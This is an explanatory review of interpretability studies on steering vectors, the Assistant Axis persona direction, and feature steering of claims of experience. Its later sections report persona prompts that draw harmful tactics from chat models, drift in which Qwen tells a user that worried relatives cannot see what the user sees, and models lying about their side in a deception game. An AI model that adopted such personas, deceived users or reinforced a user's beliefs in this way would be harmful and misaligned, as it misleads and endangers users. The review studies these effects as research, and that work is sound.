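In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. He projected the hidden states for the two kinds of answer onto the steering direction and measured their separation with d′, the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread around them. Behaviours with a higher d′ moved further under steering, and fewer of their questions moved the wrong way. In the least steerable sets, the two groups of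 hidden states overlapped heavily.

When Braun projected the same states onto directions from trained classifiers, the two classes separated almost completely, even in the poorly steerable sets. A classifier can therefore be accurate for a behaviour that steering barely changes. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because he trained and plotted the classifiers on the same 1,000 states. Llama 2 7B's states have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large a flat boundary can nearly always separate 1,000 points, whatever their labels. Even so, d′ along these directions was still lower for the less steerable sets.

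In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, including pirate talk and a Marie Curie persona, and found no relation between separation and steering success (r = −0.045, p = 0.756). Their separation measure differs from Braun's. They describe it in one place as the difference between the average hidden states of positive and negative examples, and in another as a difference in trait scores. Neither definition accounts for the spread within each group, so the groups could overlap even when their averages are far apart.

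The measures of success also differ. Braun recorded how far steering shifted the model's choices, while Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered answers, which depends partly on how strongly the model shows the trait without steering. Their scores rose at low strengths, then fell as coherence collapsed. Steering nearly matched or slightly beat prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9 for the same model) but did much worse for public figures (51.4 against 89.1), where the model needs facts about the person's life as well as their manner. So a direction could represent a role well and still fail to make the model play it convincingly.

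The disagreement probably doesn't mean that one study is wrong. A reasonable way to screen candidate directions is to measure, on new texts, how far apart the two groups lie along the direction to be added, relative to their spread. Probe accuracy and the raw distance between averages are poorer guides, and none of these measures replaces steering the model.

### When steering or ablation does nothing

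Steering can have little effect on a trait's score for several reasons, even if the model represents the trait. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) tested 53 traits in two models, and steering barely changed the traits that the models already showed strongly. These included all nine traits to do with carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, whose scores rose by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100 in the two models. The models may well represent these traits, but the scores had little room to rise.

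One of the models, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the examples of evil that the researchers needed to build an "evil" direction, but a direction taken from a fine-tuned version of the model worked in the original. The same problem could arise with stories, because a model that refuses to write certain fiction will leave gaps in the examples used to build the direction.

Steering can also have a hidden effect when the behaviour being measured almost never occurs. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear readout recovered the truth perfectly from a model's states, but small pushes along the direction did not change what the model told a rival. One version of the model, trained by reward, gave no true answers in 1,000 trials at any strength. If the log-odds of a true answer were extremely low, a small push might have raised them without producing a true answer in 1,000 trials.

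The puzzle study also shows that ablating one route can have little effect when there are several. Shih and colleagues looked for the connections that carried the edited bit to the next step of the puzzle. Under one set of rules, cutting a single connection removed 94% of the edit's effect. Under the other, cutting any one connection removed at most 24%, but cutting four together removed about 69%. An experimenter who cut those four one at a time could easily have concluded that none of them mattered much.

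The edits show the same problem with directions. Under the second set of rules, editing only along the direction with the most variation failed completely, while the rest of the edit still worked. Adding a second direction restored the full effect. A fiction direction built from averages might similarly capture the largest difference between stories and chats but miss the smaller one that the model uses. A null result is more informative when the experimenter also removes several directions together and shows that the same method works on a direction with a known effect, as Liu did with refusal.

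### When steering works by an unnatural route

Successful steering can also mislead, because the vector may put the model into a state that ordinary text never produces. In the Shih study's language tasks, the vectors that worked were longer than the typical difference between the model's states with and without the task, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. At those lengths they produced 54% of a reference effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. Scaled down to the typical difference, they produced 0.7% and 1.7%. The researchers obtained the reference effect by restoring the task's real states through all the later layers. Liu also cites a proof by Mishra and colleagues that steered states leave the set of states that prompts can reach. A fiction vector that works only at many times the typical difference between stories and chats is poor evidence about how the model handles stories.

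The controls in the previous section would not always detect this. In Llama, other vectors of the same length had little effect or the opposite effect. In Qwen, three of the comparison vectors, including one for a different task, worked slightly better than the intended vector, while a random vector was much weaker. Comparing the Qwen vector only with random ones would have led an experimenter to overestimate its specificity.

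There is a further difficulty even when the push is small. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove that many different vectors can have the same effect. For small pushes, the model's output scores change approximately in proportion to the push:

*o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv*

Here *o* is the list of scores for possible next tokens, and the matrix *J* gives the rate at which each score changes with each number in the state. Suppose a vector *v₀* makes no difference to the output, so that *Jv₀ = 0*. Then

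*J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv*

and adding *v + v₀* has the same effect as adding *v*. Any multiple of *v₀* would do as well, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

In the two-number example from the previous section, suppose the output depends only on the first number in the state. Steering along *v* = (0.6, 0.8) or *v′* = (0.6, −0.8) raises that number by 0.6 per unit. The cosine similarity of the two directions is −0.28, where 1 means that vectors point the same way and 0 means that they are perpendicular. An experimenter who only adds vectors could not tell which of the two the model uses.

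Other measurements, which the proof does not consider, can distinguish *v* from *v′*. The state (2, 1) has a projection of 2 on *v* but only 0.4 on *v′*, so the two would give different readings as probes. Ablating *v* reduces the state's first coordinate from 2 to 0.8, while ablating *v′* reduces it only to 1.76. The ambiguity is therefore worst for a study that relies on addition alone. Probing and ablation would still miss a component that never varies in ordinary text and never affects the output, but such a component would not matter to a claim about what the model uses.

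The proof covers only one layer and small steering vectors. It also assumes that a vector with no effect on one prompt has no effect on any other, which may be false because *J* changes with the prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on five traits in two models. Vectors from two extraction methods had cosine similarities from −0.54 to +0.32, yet classifiers gave the steered texts almost equal scores.

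But when they measured the output scores of Qwen2.5 3B directly, adding a perpendicular vector to the truthfulness vector shifted the scores by 118.2, slightly more than the 113.1 shift from the truthfulness vector itself. The perpendicular vector was clearly not harmless in the sense of the proof, and the classifiers were too coarse to detect its effect. Most framing studies would face the same problem, because a judge model that rates whether a reply sounds fictional is also coarse.

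Venkatesh and Kurapath conclude that behavioural evidence alone does not justify saying that a vector represents a concept. The argument that models mark speech as non-literal can still hold if it claims only that some part of the model's state functions as a mark and that steering along the direction changes it. Other directions might change it too.

### A decisive test of a fiction direction

The test uses several hundred short sentences, including checkable facts, reports such as "The bridge is closed" and claims of feeling. Each sentence appears unchanged in five settings. The Assistant says it sincerely, a witness says it sincerely in an interview, a character says it in a story, the model says it in a role requested by a user, and the Assistant says it in its own voice during a game of make-believe. Half of the texts in each setting are plain and half are ornate. The sincere witness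 and the Assistant's game are included to separate a change of frame from a change of speaker.

The experimenter builds the direction from half of the stories and the Assistant's sincere statements. The probe must then separate framed from sincere speech in the remaining texts, including the roles and games. The experimenter uses a separate set of examples to choose the layer and steering strength, and fixes both, along with the effect size that will count as a pass, before looking at the final results.

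The experimenter writes further openings that leave the frame unclear, such as a request to "continue" a single line of dialogue. Without steering, the model should treat the sentence as real about half the time. The experimenter then sets the projection on the direction to its average in either real stories or sincere chat, which keeps the change to a natural size, and steers only on the tokens of the sentence. After steering ends, the user asks a question, always at the same point in the conversation, because *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points.

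Some questions ask directly whether the sentence was part of a story, with the answer labels reversed in half of the trials. Others require the sentence as a premise, such as whether to take another route home, and a third group is unrelated to the frame, such as how many words the sentence has. The same questions follow real stories and sincere chats, to show how a natural change of frame affects the answers. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* similarly scores steering by how close the resulting behaviour is to what a real change of instruction would produce.

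The controls include random and reversed-label vectors, matched for how much they disturb the model, and directions for ornate prose, another speaker and fear. The whole procedure also runs on explicit stories, where lowering the projection onto the direction tests whether the direction is necessary.

The numbers in the next table are invented. Direction A behaves as a mark of non-literal speech should, while direction B can be read by a probe but not used to steer the model. "Raised" means the direction is set to its average in stories, and "lowered" means it is set to its average in sincere chat.

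| Invented result | No steering | Direction A | Direction B | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy on held-out texts | – | 94% | 96% | 50% |
| Says the sentence was part of a story, projection raised | 48% | 87% | 50% | 48% |
| Same question, projection lowered | 48% | 12% | 47% | 49% |
| Same question, raised, answer labels reversed | 49% | 85% | 49% | 48% |
| Advises another route because of the bridge, raised | 52% | 16% | 51% | 52% |
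| Counts the words in the sentence correctly, raised | 93% | 92% | 93% | 92% |
| Theatrical style on a scale of 0 to 10, raised | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 2.2 |

An experimenter who had only probes would choose direction B, which classifies slightly better. But changing B within its normal range doesn't affect the model's answers. If a change ten times as large raises the share of "part of a story" answers to 70%, but the share falls to 31% when the answer labels are reversed, then steering is favouring a letter, as the output-words explanation predicts. The model could still use B as one of several routes to its answer, so the experimenter should remove B together with other directions that separate the same texts before concluding that the model doesn't use it.

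Direction A shifts the answers both ways, still does so when the labels are reversed, and changes the advice about the route without affecting word count or style. Suppose that after real stories the model advises another route 9% of the time, so the 16% with A is most of the way to the effect of a natural change of frame. Suppose also that in explicit stories, lowering A reduces "part of a story" answers only from 96% to 63%. That would show that A is not the only way the model keeps track of the frame, but it would not refute the existence of the mark, because the model can still use the words of the story.

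Mixed results would support other explanations. If A changed the answers about fear but not those about the bridge, trained disclaimers would be the more likely explanation. If A affected the interview with the sincere witness as much as the stories, it would be tracking who is speaking.

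## Persona directions and the switch from the Assistant to a character

When a chat model agrees to play a ghost, it changes speaker and enters a fictional frame at the same time, so a direction that tracks one change could easily be mistaken for a direction that tracks the other. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues studied the change of speaker and were not looking for a mark of non-literal speech. But they steered models between the Assistant and other characters and asked the models who they were, and the answers bear directly on whether such a mark exists.

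### Building the axis

With help from Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers drew up 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and five system prompts for each (a system prompt is an instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts). They used 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as what the speaker thinks of people who take credit for others' work. Three chat models answered every question under every prompt: Gemma 2 27B from Google, Qwen 3 32B from Alibaba and Llama 3.3 70B from Meta. Each model therefore gave 1,200 answers per role. Each also gave 1,200 answers as itself, with either a neutral instruction or none.

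Another model then graded the role-play. An answer counted as fully in role if it never mentioned being an AI, and as somewhat in role if the speaker still called itself an AI but showed some of the character's attributes. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the hidden states separately over the answers in each grade, so a role such as the robot could have two role vectors. This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model.

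To see how these vectors differ, they used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to it, and so on. Four components covered 70% of the variation in Gemma's role vectors, compared with eight for Qwen and 19 for Llama. In all three models, the first component ran from characters such as the bard and the ghost to evaluators, reviewers and consultants. The roles fell in much the same order along this component in every model, with correlations above 0.92.

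The models' default answers lay almost at the consultant end. If 0 and 1 mark the two most extreme roles on a component, the Assistant was only 0.03 from the edge on the first component, but at least 0.27 from either edge on the others that Lu and colleagues checked. They therefore took the Assistant Axis to be the usual difference of averages, with only the fully played roles on one side:

*axis = (mean state of default answers) − (mean of role vectors fully in role)*

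At the middle layer of each model, this vector had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. Lu and colleagues recommend the difference of averages for other models, because their first component might represent something else.

The roles spread out along the first component according to how much they resemble the Assistant. If the component mainly captured the role-play frame, they would cluster at some distance from the Assistant, since a model playing an evaluator is role-playing as much as one playing a ghost. This is early evidence that the component mainly captures something else, but it is ambiguous because a model told to be a consultant often still calls itself an AI, so the roles nearest the Assistant may be only partly played.

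### Pushing models away from the Assistant

For the main steering test, Lu and colleagues chose the 50 roles closest to the Assistant end of the axis, such as researcher, debugger and lawyer, because unsteered models usually adopt these roles while still identifying as an AI. They wrote four new system prompts for each role and paired them with five questions about identity, including "Who are you?", "Where did you come from?" and "Are you role-playing?". They then added a multiple of the axis to the activations at a middle layer, at every token, and a judge model labeled who was speaking in each reply.

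When Qwen was playing an economist without steering and was asked where it came from, it answered that it was a large language model developed by Tongyi Lab, part of Alibaba. When steered away from the Assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Under stronger steering, it gave something closer to a sermon, telling the listener to go out and find the answer because nothing else would set them free. The pattern was similar when Qwen played a debugger. Without steering, it gave its name as Qwen. As steering increased, it said it was Alex Carter, a developer with more than a decade of experience, and then "C-17", a coder who prays to a god of code.

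The three models responded differently to the same kind of steering. Llama left the Assistant persona most readily, and in the planner role it introduced itself as Ethan Thompson even without steering. Its new personas were split evenly between humans and nonhuman characters with software-like names. Gemma seldom claimed to be human and more often took on a nonhuman character, while Qwen was the most likely to invent a human life.

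At high steering strength, Llama and Gemma both turned to mystical, theatrical prose. Gemma's judge spoke as the gavel and the scales of justice, and Llama's planner said the cosmos had named it Ka'zion. Qwen kept to human biographies for longer and took on a similar voice only at extreme strengths. Anthropic, where several of the researchers work, suggests in its summary of the study that this voice may be what "average role-playing" looks like when a model is steered far enough.

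### Base models and drifting conversations

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Lu and colleagues took the axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. They had the base models continue openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 continuations of each opening at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant end produced more therapists and consultants and fewer speakers with a religious or spiritual purpose. The self-descriptions became friendlier and more helpful, but Gemma's speakers also became less outgoing and less anxious, and Llama's less curious and less creative.

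Base models have no default voice, so in them the axis cannot separate a model's own speech from speech in a role. It appears to separate kinds of people instead. Lu and colleagues conclude that the Assistant mostly inherits the helpful kinds and gains other associations, such as being an AI, in later training. They also ran the chat version's role-play answers through base Gemma and found nearly the same first component as in the chat model (cosine similarity 0.93). This result is weaker support than it looks because both models read the same text.

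Models also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues had three other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations for each of four subjects: coding, writing help, therapy-like talks and philosophical discussions about AI. The tested models stayed within the Assistant's usual range during coding and writing help. In the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, all three tested models drifted towards the other end of the axis, whichever model played the user.

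The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from one reply to the next. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept a model near the Assistant. Emotional disclosures, demands that it describe its own experience, and requests to write in a particular author's voice moved it away.

This drift counts against the view that the axis marks speech as non-literal. A simulated user who confides that her hands shook in a pottery class has not started a role-play, and a model that tracked frames should treat the exchange as sincere. The model's position on the axis changed anyway. If the model took the whole conversation for a scene in a drama, the mark would be wrong about the frame in the cases where accuracy matters most. In one of the study's case histories, Qwen drifted while a user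 developed a theory about AI sentience, and ended by telling the user that worried relatives could not see what the user saw.

### Harmful requests and capping

Lu and colleagues also tested prompts that use a persona to get harmful answers, such as an instruction to be a violent activist followed by a question about tactics. They took 1,100 pairs of persona prompts and questions, covering 44 kinds of harm, from an existing collection. The models gave harmful answers to 65.3% to 88.5% of them. Without the persona prompt, the same kind of question produced harmful answers in 0.5% to 4.5% of cases. A judge model rated the answers and agreed with a human on 91.6% of 200 samples.

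Steering towards the Assistant substantially lowered the rate of harmful responses. Outright refusals rose only slightly in some models, and the models usually still answered the question but gave harmless advice. When playing an activist, for example, the steered model recommended boycotts, while the unsteered model had recommended sabotage. Gemma, playing a college cheat who had never been caught, still began by conceding that traditional study methods were sometimes not enough, but its tips were now about tutors and time management. Steering away from the Assistant raised the rate of harmful responses slightly.

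Characters farther from the Assistant are more likely to give harmful answers, but distance alone doesn't determine whether they will. In a separate experiment, the first turn of a conversation assigned one of the 275 roles, and the second asked a harmful question. The first answer's distance from the Assistant correlated moderately with how often the second answer was harmful (r between 0.39 and 0.52). The angel and the demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Answers near the Assistant end were very rarely followed by harmful ones.

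Constant steering can damage a model's other abilities, which is why Lu and colleagues developed capping. They capped eight layers in Qwen (46 to 53 of 64) and sixteen in Llama (56 to 71 of 80). Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% (roughly 50% in Anthropic's summary), while scores for following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence were roughly unchanged, with a few improving slightly. The reduction may be somewhat overstated, because Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the cap by comparing results on these same kinds of test. It is also relative, so at starting rates of 65% to 89%, a 60% cut would still leave more than a quarter of the prompts producing harmful answers.

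One conversation, run with and without capping, is more useful for the question of framing than the averages. A user told Qwen to be an information broker who arranges insider trading. Without capping, the projection on the axis started far from the Assistant. It fell when the user asked about the broker's background, which Qwen had to invent, and rose when the user asked for explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough explanations, it was back in the Assistant's range, and Qwen refused to help with a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. With capping, Qwen still accepted the role of broker but refused the unethical requests or redirected them.

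The capped broker shows that a model can stay in a role while its position on the axis is held near the Assistant, which suggests that the axis is not what makes the model treat the exchange as a role. But the uncapped conversation allows another interpretation. The projection falls when the broker describes an invented past and rises when it gives advice on researching shares, which the speaker would put forward as true even while playing a role. This is roughly what one would expect if the projection tracked, sentence by sentence, whether speech is meant literally. One would also expect it if the projection tracked how much an answer sounds like an assistant explaining something, and a single conversation can't distinguish the two.

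### A lost mark or another part

Two explanations are possible for why steering gave the economist a birthplace. In the first, the unsteered model is an Assistant playing an economist, and it knows something like "I am only playing" while it plays the role. Steering removes that knowledge, and the role continues as if it were real. In the second, the model never had this knowledge. Before steering, the network was writing the lines of an AI told to act as an economist, and under steering it wrote the lines of an economist.

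The study comes closest to asking about this switch with the question "Are you role-playing?" Without steering, Llama as an economist and Qwen as an instructor said yes, while Gemma as a generalist said it was not really a generalist in the way a human is. After steering, Qwen's instructor said that role-playing was close to the truth but not quite it, and that it did not pretend to be something it was not. Gemma's generalist answered "Perhaps" and asked whether every utterance is a performance. Llama's economist insisted on being an economist, then described putting on the economist's cloak "in this role".

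These are single published examples, one pair for each model, so they show what can happen but not how often. They fit badly with the idea that the axis carries a non-literal mark in the obvious way. One end of the axis is the average of answers given in requested roles, which are framed speech. If the idea were right, pushing a model towards that end should strengthen the mark and make the model quicker to admit that it is playing, but the steered models were more evasive about it.

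The way Lu and colleagues built the axis offers a simpler explanation for the evasion. For the role end, they used only answers that never mentioned being an AI, so the direction partly contrasts text that includes such admissions with text that omits them. Steering toward the role end would therefore suppress the admissions whether or not the model has any record that it is playing a role. This is the rival explanation based on trained disclaimers. A denial in character also tells us little about what the network represents, since a good actor asked on stage whether he is acting will say no as part of the role.

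The mystical voice is better evidence than the invented birthplace that steering changes which character the model plays. If steering only removed the model's knowledge that it is playing a role, stronger steering should produce a more convinced economist. In Llama and Gemma, it instead produced a mystic that no prompt had requested. The birthplace fits either explanation, because an economist that no longer treats the role as a game would still need some answer when asked where it came from.

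The study tests control in both directions more fully than the other three premises in the argument for a mark. Steering away from the Assistant led models to take on roles completely, and steering towards it restored the Assistant's conduct. But every prompt in the identity test already assigned a role, so steering made partial role-play complete rather than turning plain conversation into pretence. Capping also cannot substitute for ablation.

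The study also tests separation, but only between the Assistant and other characters, and the Assistant is its only sincere speaker. That comparison can't distinguish an axis for frames from an axis for speakers, though the drift in emotional conversations favours speakers. The premise that style and content stay the same clearly fails at high strength, although capping at moderate strength left the models' abilities largely intact. The study doesn't show what the models would do later, because the steering was still on when the model answered the identity question. The exchange ended there, with no follow-up question about whether anyone had really been born in São Paulo.

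In *Many Are My Names*, a smaller study, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) look more closely at whether the Assistant is still present behind a role. They collected 42,500 short replies from Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, as it answered as the Assistant, answered as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or wrote a story. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that differed between these settings and still did so when the prompts were reworded, keeping 108 at an early layer, 225 at a middle layer and 196 at a late layer. They labelled each feature by steering with it and having a judge model describe the change.

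Role-play shared 30, 44 and 24 of these features with the Assistant at the three layers, whereas stories shared only 1, 7 and 4. The few features that bring out the Assistant's own traits were active at every layer in role-play but absent from the middle and late layers in stories. So the model seems to retain part of the Assistant when it plays a character but not when it writes about one. This supports the picture of one persona playing another, at least for requested roles. It also suggests that "framed speech" may not be a single state inside the model, in which case a direction built from roles could fail on fiction.

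Danilov and colleagues also found four features at the early layer that, when steered, made the Assistant reappear and comment on the task, for example by describing how it would play the character. Three of the four did so even after the character had spoken, provided that the steering covered part of the user's next message. The information that there was a role to play was evidently still recoverable during the role-play, but the model could have got it from the original instruction, which was still in the conversation. From the output alone, a reader would again see one speaker replace another.

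A group of features that Danilov and colleagues call Immersive Simulation Mode comes closest to a mark shared by roles and stories, and it distinguishes both from the detached Assistant. It has the same weakness as the axis, since it sometimes activated in the default setting, with no role or story, when a user expressed strong emotion. The Assistant then became theatrical. Gemma entered the mode at once, while Llama 3.1 8B, on which the researchers repeated their main tests, entered it gradually over several turns.

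### Whether role vectors do what their names say

The axis summarizes hundreds of roles, and its parts have their own labels, such as "skeptic" or "judge". The reliability of those labels also matters for framing, since a "fiction" direction would be named in the same way. The method comes from *Persona Vectors* (Chen and colleagues, 2025) and starts with a plain-language description of a trait. An automated pipeline generates answers that show the trait and answers that don't, filters them, and takes the usual difference of averages. Chen and colleagues built vectors for evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination, and used them to monitor and steer models. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracting such a vector can also suppress traits that fine-tuning accidentally introduced.

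Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, tested whether role vectors would reduce sycophancy even though they were not built for that purpose. They used the vectors for Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate released by Lu and colleagues, each computed as the model's average activation in the role minus its average activation in the default state. The test had 300 questions on philosophical views, each stating the user's opinion and offering two answers. They measured the log-odds of choosing the answer that agreed with the user, and compared the role vectors with a vector made from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers.

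| Change in log-odds of agreeing with the user | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Vector built for sycophancy | −0.88 | −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −0.71 | −1.82 |
| Judge | −0.56 | −1.70 |
| Devil's Advocate | −0.52 | −2.27 |
| Ten random vectors at the roles' strength, average | −0.15 | −0.76 |
| Spread (standard deviation) of the random vectors | 0.15 | 0.91 |

On average, the three roles produced 68% of the purpose-built vector's effect on Gemma and 98% on Qwen. However, the roles' effects were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond the average for random vectors on Gemma, but only 1.0 to 1.7 on Qwen. Adding almost any vector of that size makes Qwen somewhat less agreeable. Qwen is also the model that claimed to be born in São Paulo, so a single transcript of it changing character under steering is weak evidence about the direction that was added.

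The role names were also an unreliable guide in other ways. Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator did not reliably make models more agreeable, and Qwen ended up repeating a phrase about the truth when pushed strongly towards Pacifist. Scientist and Contrarian both reduced sycophancy, but only when Gemma was pushed towards the role and Qwen away from it. On Gemma, the Judge vector was closer to Peacekeeper (cosine similarity 0.65) than to either of the other critical roles.

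The skeptic and the devil's advocate are the most interesting pair for studying framed speech, because a skeptic doubts sincerely while a devil's advocate argues a case without having to believe it. Their vectors were quite similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.64 on Gemma and 0.71 on Qwen. Both vectors probably mostly represent the disagreement that the two roles share. The difference between them could still encode whether the speaker is sincere, but Kelkar and colleagues had no reason to examine that. They did check 16 factual claims on Qwen. All 16 answers remained correct with the Skeptic or Judge vector, while three were unresolved with the Devil's Advocate vector, according to an AI grader that knew which condition it was grading.

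A vector can also change how a model talks without a matching change in what it does. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) built vectors for altruism and forgiveness in Qwen 2.5 7B and had the model play economic games. In the Dictator Game, a player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another player. Steering toward altruism did change the decision: the model gave $15 on average without steering and up to $55 with the altruism vector. But steering away from altruism also increased its offers beyond a certain strength.

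The gap between what the model said and what it did was larger for forgiveness. In a game where the other player had already betrayed the model's trust, steering towards forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving to a judge model, but it risked less money. At high strength it talked of "rebuilding confidence" and sent around $30 as a cautious gesture. Without steering, it was more inclined to sympathise with the other player and think about what both might gain. Sun and Zhang saw a smaller gap in a game about making amends, where altruism ratings tripled as steering increased but the money offered rose by only half. A judge of fictional style could be misled in the same way.

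Research on simulated users shows most clearly that a direction can switch speakers without any fiction. Developers often test chatbots on other models that pretend to be customers, and these models tend to be too polite and too persistent. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a model reflect on each of 720 real conversations twice, once as the user and once as the assistant, and took the average difference between the two. Both reflections concern the same conversation, so the content is better matched than in the Assistant Axis.

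Adding the vector to Qwen 3.5 9B made its requests shorter, more casual and less dense with information. On a scale from 1 to 5 for how much a message resembled a real user's, the score rose from 1.51 to 3.76 at the best layer, and steering the other way lowered it to 1.05. The vector also pointed slightly away from most traits expected of an assistant, such as being cooperative and accommodating. The steered model writes like somebody else, but a request for help with flat-pack furniture is still literal, so these results don't involve a mark of non-literal speech.

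Steering made the simulated users more exaggerated as well as more realistic. In mathematics tutoring, real students expressed doubt in 33.7% of their messages, compared with 39.4% for the unsteered model playing a student and 57.2% for the strongly steered one. The rate of mistakes was 9.7% for real students, 12.7% for the unsteered model and 24.7% for the strongly steered one. When the prompt also described a particular student, strong steering made that student's features less distinct. A judge ranked four versions of each conversation by how distinctly they showed these features. The most strongly steered version came last in 38% to 39% of comparisons, and the unsteered one in 21% to 22%. Jeong and colleagues conclude that a general user vector can override an individual's features. Something similar may explain why the economist turned into a mystic, because the Assistant Axis contains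 the average of hundreds of characters and very little about the one in the prompt.

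## Role-play features, emotion directions and first-person claims of feeling

The persona experiments changed who was speaking. Two further studies are more relevant to claims such as "I am frightened", because they steered a chat model while it spoke as an AI, then examined what it claimed to experience or how it behaved.

### Turning "role-play" down in Llama

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) began with a prompt that directs a model's attention to itself. The prompt introduces a "self-referential feedback loop" and instructs the model to focus on focus itself, keep to the present state and remain disciplined. After the model responds in this way, the user asks what, if anything, the direct subjective experience is.

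The researchers, from the company AE Studio, ran this 50 times on each of seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Six of the models claimed an experience in 96% to 100% of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66%. In three control conditions, the same question came after a prompt about Roman history, after a prompt about consciousness as a concept, or with no prompt before it. The models almost never claimed an experience in these conditions, except for Claude 4 Opus, which did so in 82% of trials after the history prompt and in all trials with no prompt.

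These claims could easily be role-play, since the prompt reads like the opening of an exercise. To test this, Berg and colleagues used Llama 3.3 70B, whose hidden states are open to outside researchers and for which Goodfire's *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* had introduced a sparse autoencoder. They picked features with labels about deception or role-play, such as "Tactical deception and misdirection methods" and "The assistant is actively roleplaying a character or persona". They ran the self-referential prompt while steering these features, then asked the model, "Are you subjectively conscious in this moment?" and told it to answer honestly.

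They first set one feature at a time to levels between −0.6 and +0.6, with ten random seeds at each level. For all six plotted features, lowering the feature brought "yes" answers close to 100% and raising it cut them sharply. In a pooled test, they moved two to four randomly chosen features together in each trial, either down (−0.6 to −0.4) or up (+0.4 to +0.6). The table gives the pooled results and the accompanying checks.

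| Test | Features lowered | Features raised |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be conscious after the self-referential prompt (50 trials each way) | 96% | 16% |
| Claims experience in any of the three control conditions (20 trials each) | 0% | 0% |
| Truthful answers on TruthfulQA (817 questions) | 44% | 20% |
| Toxic content, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| Political bias, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.35 | 1.90 |
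| Violent, sexual and self-harm content, rated from 1 to 5 | 1.00 to 1.05 | 1.00 to 1.10 |

TruthfulQA is a set of questions that test whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Lowering the features gave more truthful answers than raising them in 28 of the 29 subject categories that allowed a comparison.

### From suppression to sincerity

The result invites an argument with four steps:

1. These features track whether the model is performing, either in a role or in a deception.
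2. Lowering them makes the model perform less.
3. If the claims of experience were a performance, lowering the features should therefore make the claims rarer.
4. The claims were far more common with the features low than with the features high.

The claims would then not be a performance. Berg and colleagues add that the result, taken at face value, implies the model may be role-playing its denials. *The state of AI consciousness research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sympathetically presents the same reasoning, that if the claims were an act, making the model more willing to deceive should have produced more of them.

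The difference in the fourth step is reliable, because 96% against 16% in 50 trials each is far outside sampling error. But Berg and colleagues report no unsteered rate for the pooled test. If unsteered Llama already said "yes" nine times out of ten, lowering the features did very little, and the finding is mostly that raising them strongly stops the claims. They also report no random-feature control. The TruthfulQA result has the same problem, since 20% against 44% could mean that raising the features damages the model's answers while lowering them changes nothing.

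Berg and colleagues discuss a further weakness in the step to sincerity. A model might produce first-person talk of experience by drawing on novels, dialogue and introspective essays in its training data, without internally representing that talk as role-play. Features for overt role-play would then stay inactive even though the talk was not a sincere report. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related point about Shanahan and colleagues' account of chat as role-play, which is that the same model can play characters that claim consciousness just as well as characters that deny it. Showing that a denial is a performance would therefore not show that the opposite claim is sincere, because the model could be playing a character in both cases.

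Berg and colleagues also rely on an experiment in which models described their state in exactly five adjectives. Answers from different companies' models were more alike after the self-referential prompt (average similarity 0.657) than after the history prompt (0.628) or in the other two control conditions (0.587 and 0.603). Berg and colleagues think role-play doesn't easily explain this, since each company's model should invent its own character. However, much of the shared vocabulary comes from the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined", and four of those five words appear in the prompt or differ from words in it only in their endings.

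### Do the labels fit the features?

The first step of the argument depends on the labels, and one of them fits its feature badly. One of the six features that Berg and colleagues plotted is labelled "Instructions to maintain roleplay by concealing artificial nature". A model hiding its artificial nature ought to claim a human inner life, but raising this feature made the model deny being conscious, typically while calling itself a program or a machine. Perhaps the feature is active on instructions that mention being an AI, whatever they ask for, so raising it makes the model talk about being an AI.

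DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *The Secret Agenda*, tested whether features labelled as deception affect actual lying. They adapted a party game in which one player, the Slugmaster, secretly leads the opposing side. Each model was given an invented transcript that stops when the other players demand to know which side it is on. All 38 models lied at least once. The researchers then steered Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's features, including one labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which Berg and colleagues also used. The model kept claiming to be a Snail when it was the Slugmaster, whether the feature was set to −1 or +1. Steering a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the tool itself worked.

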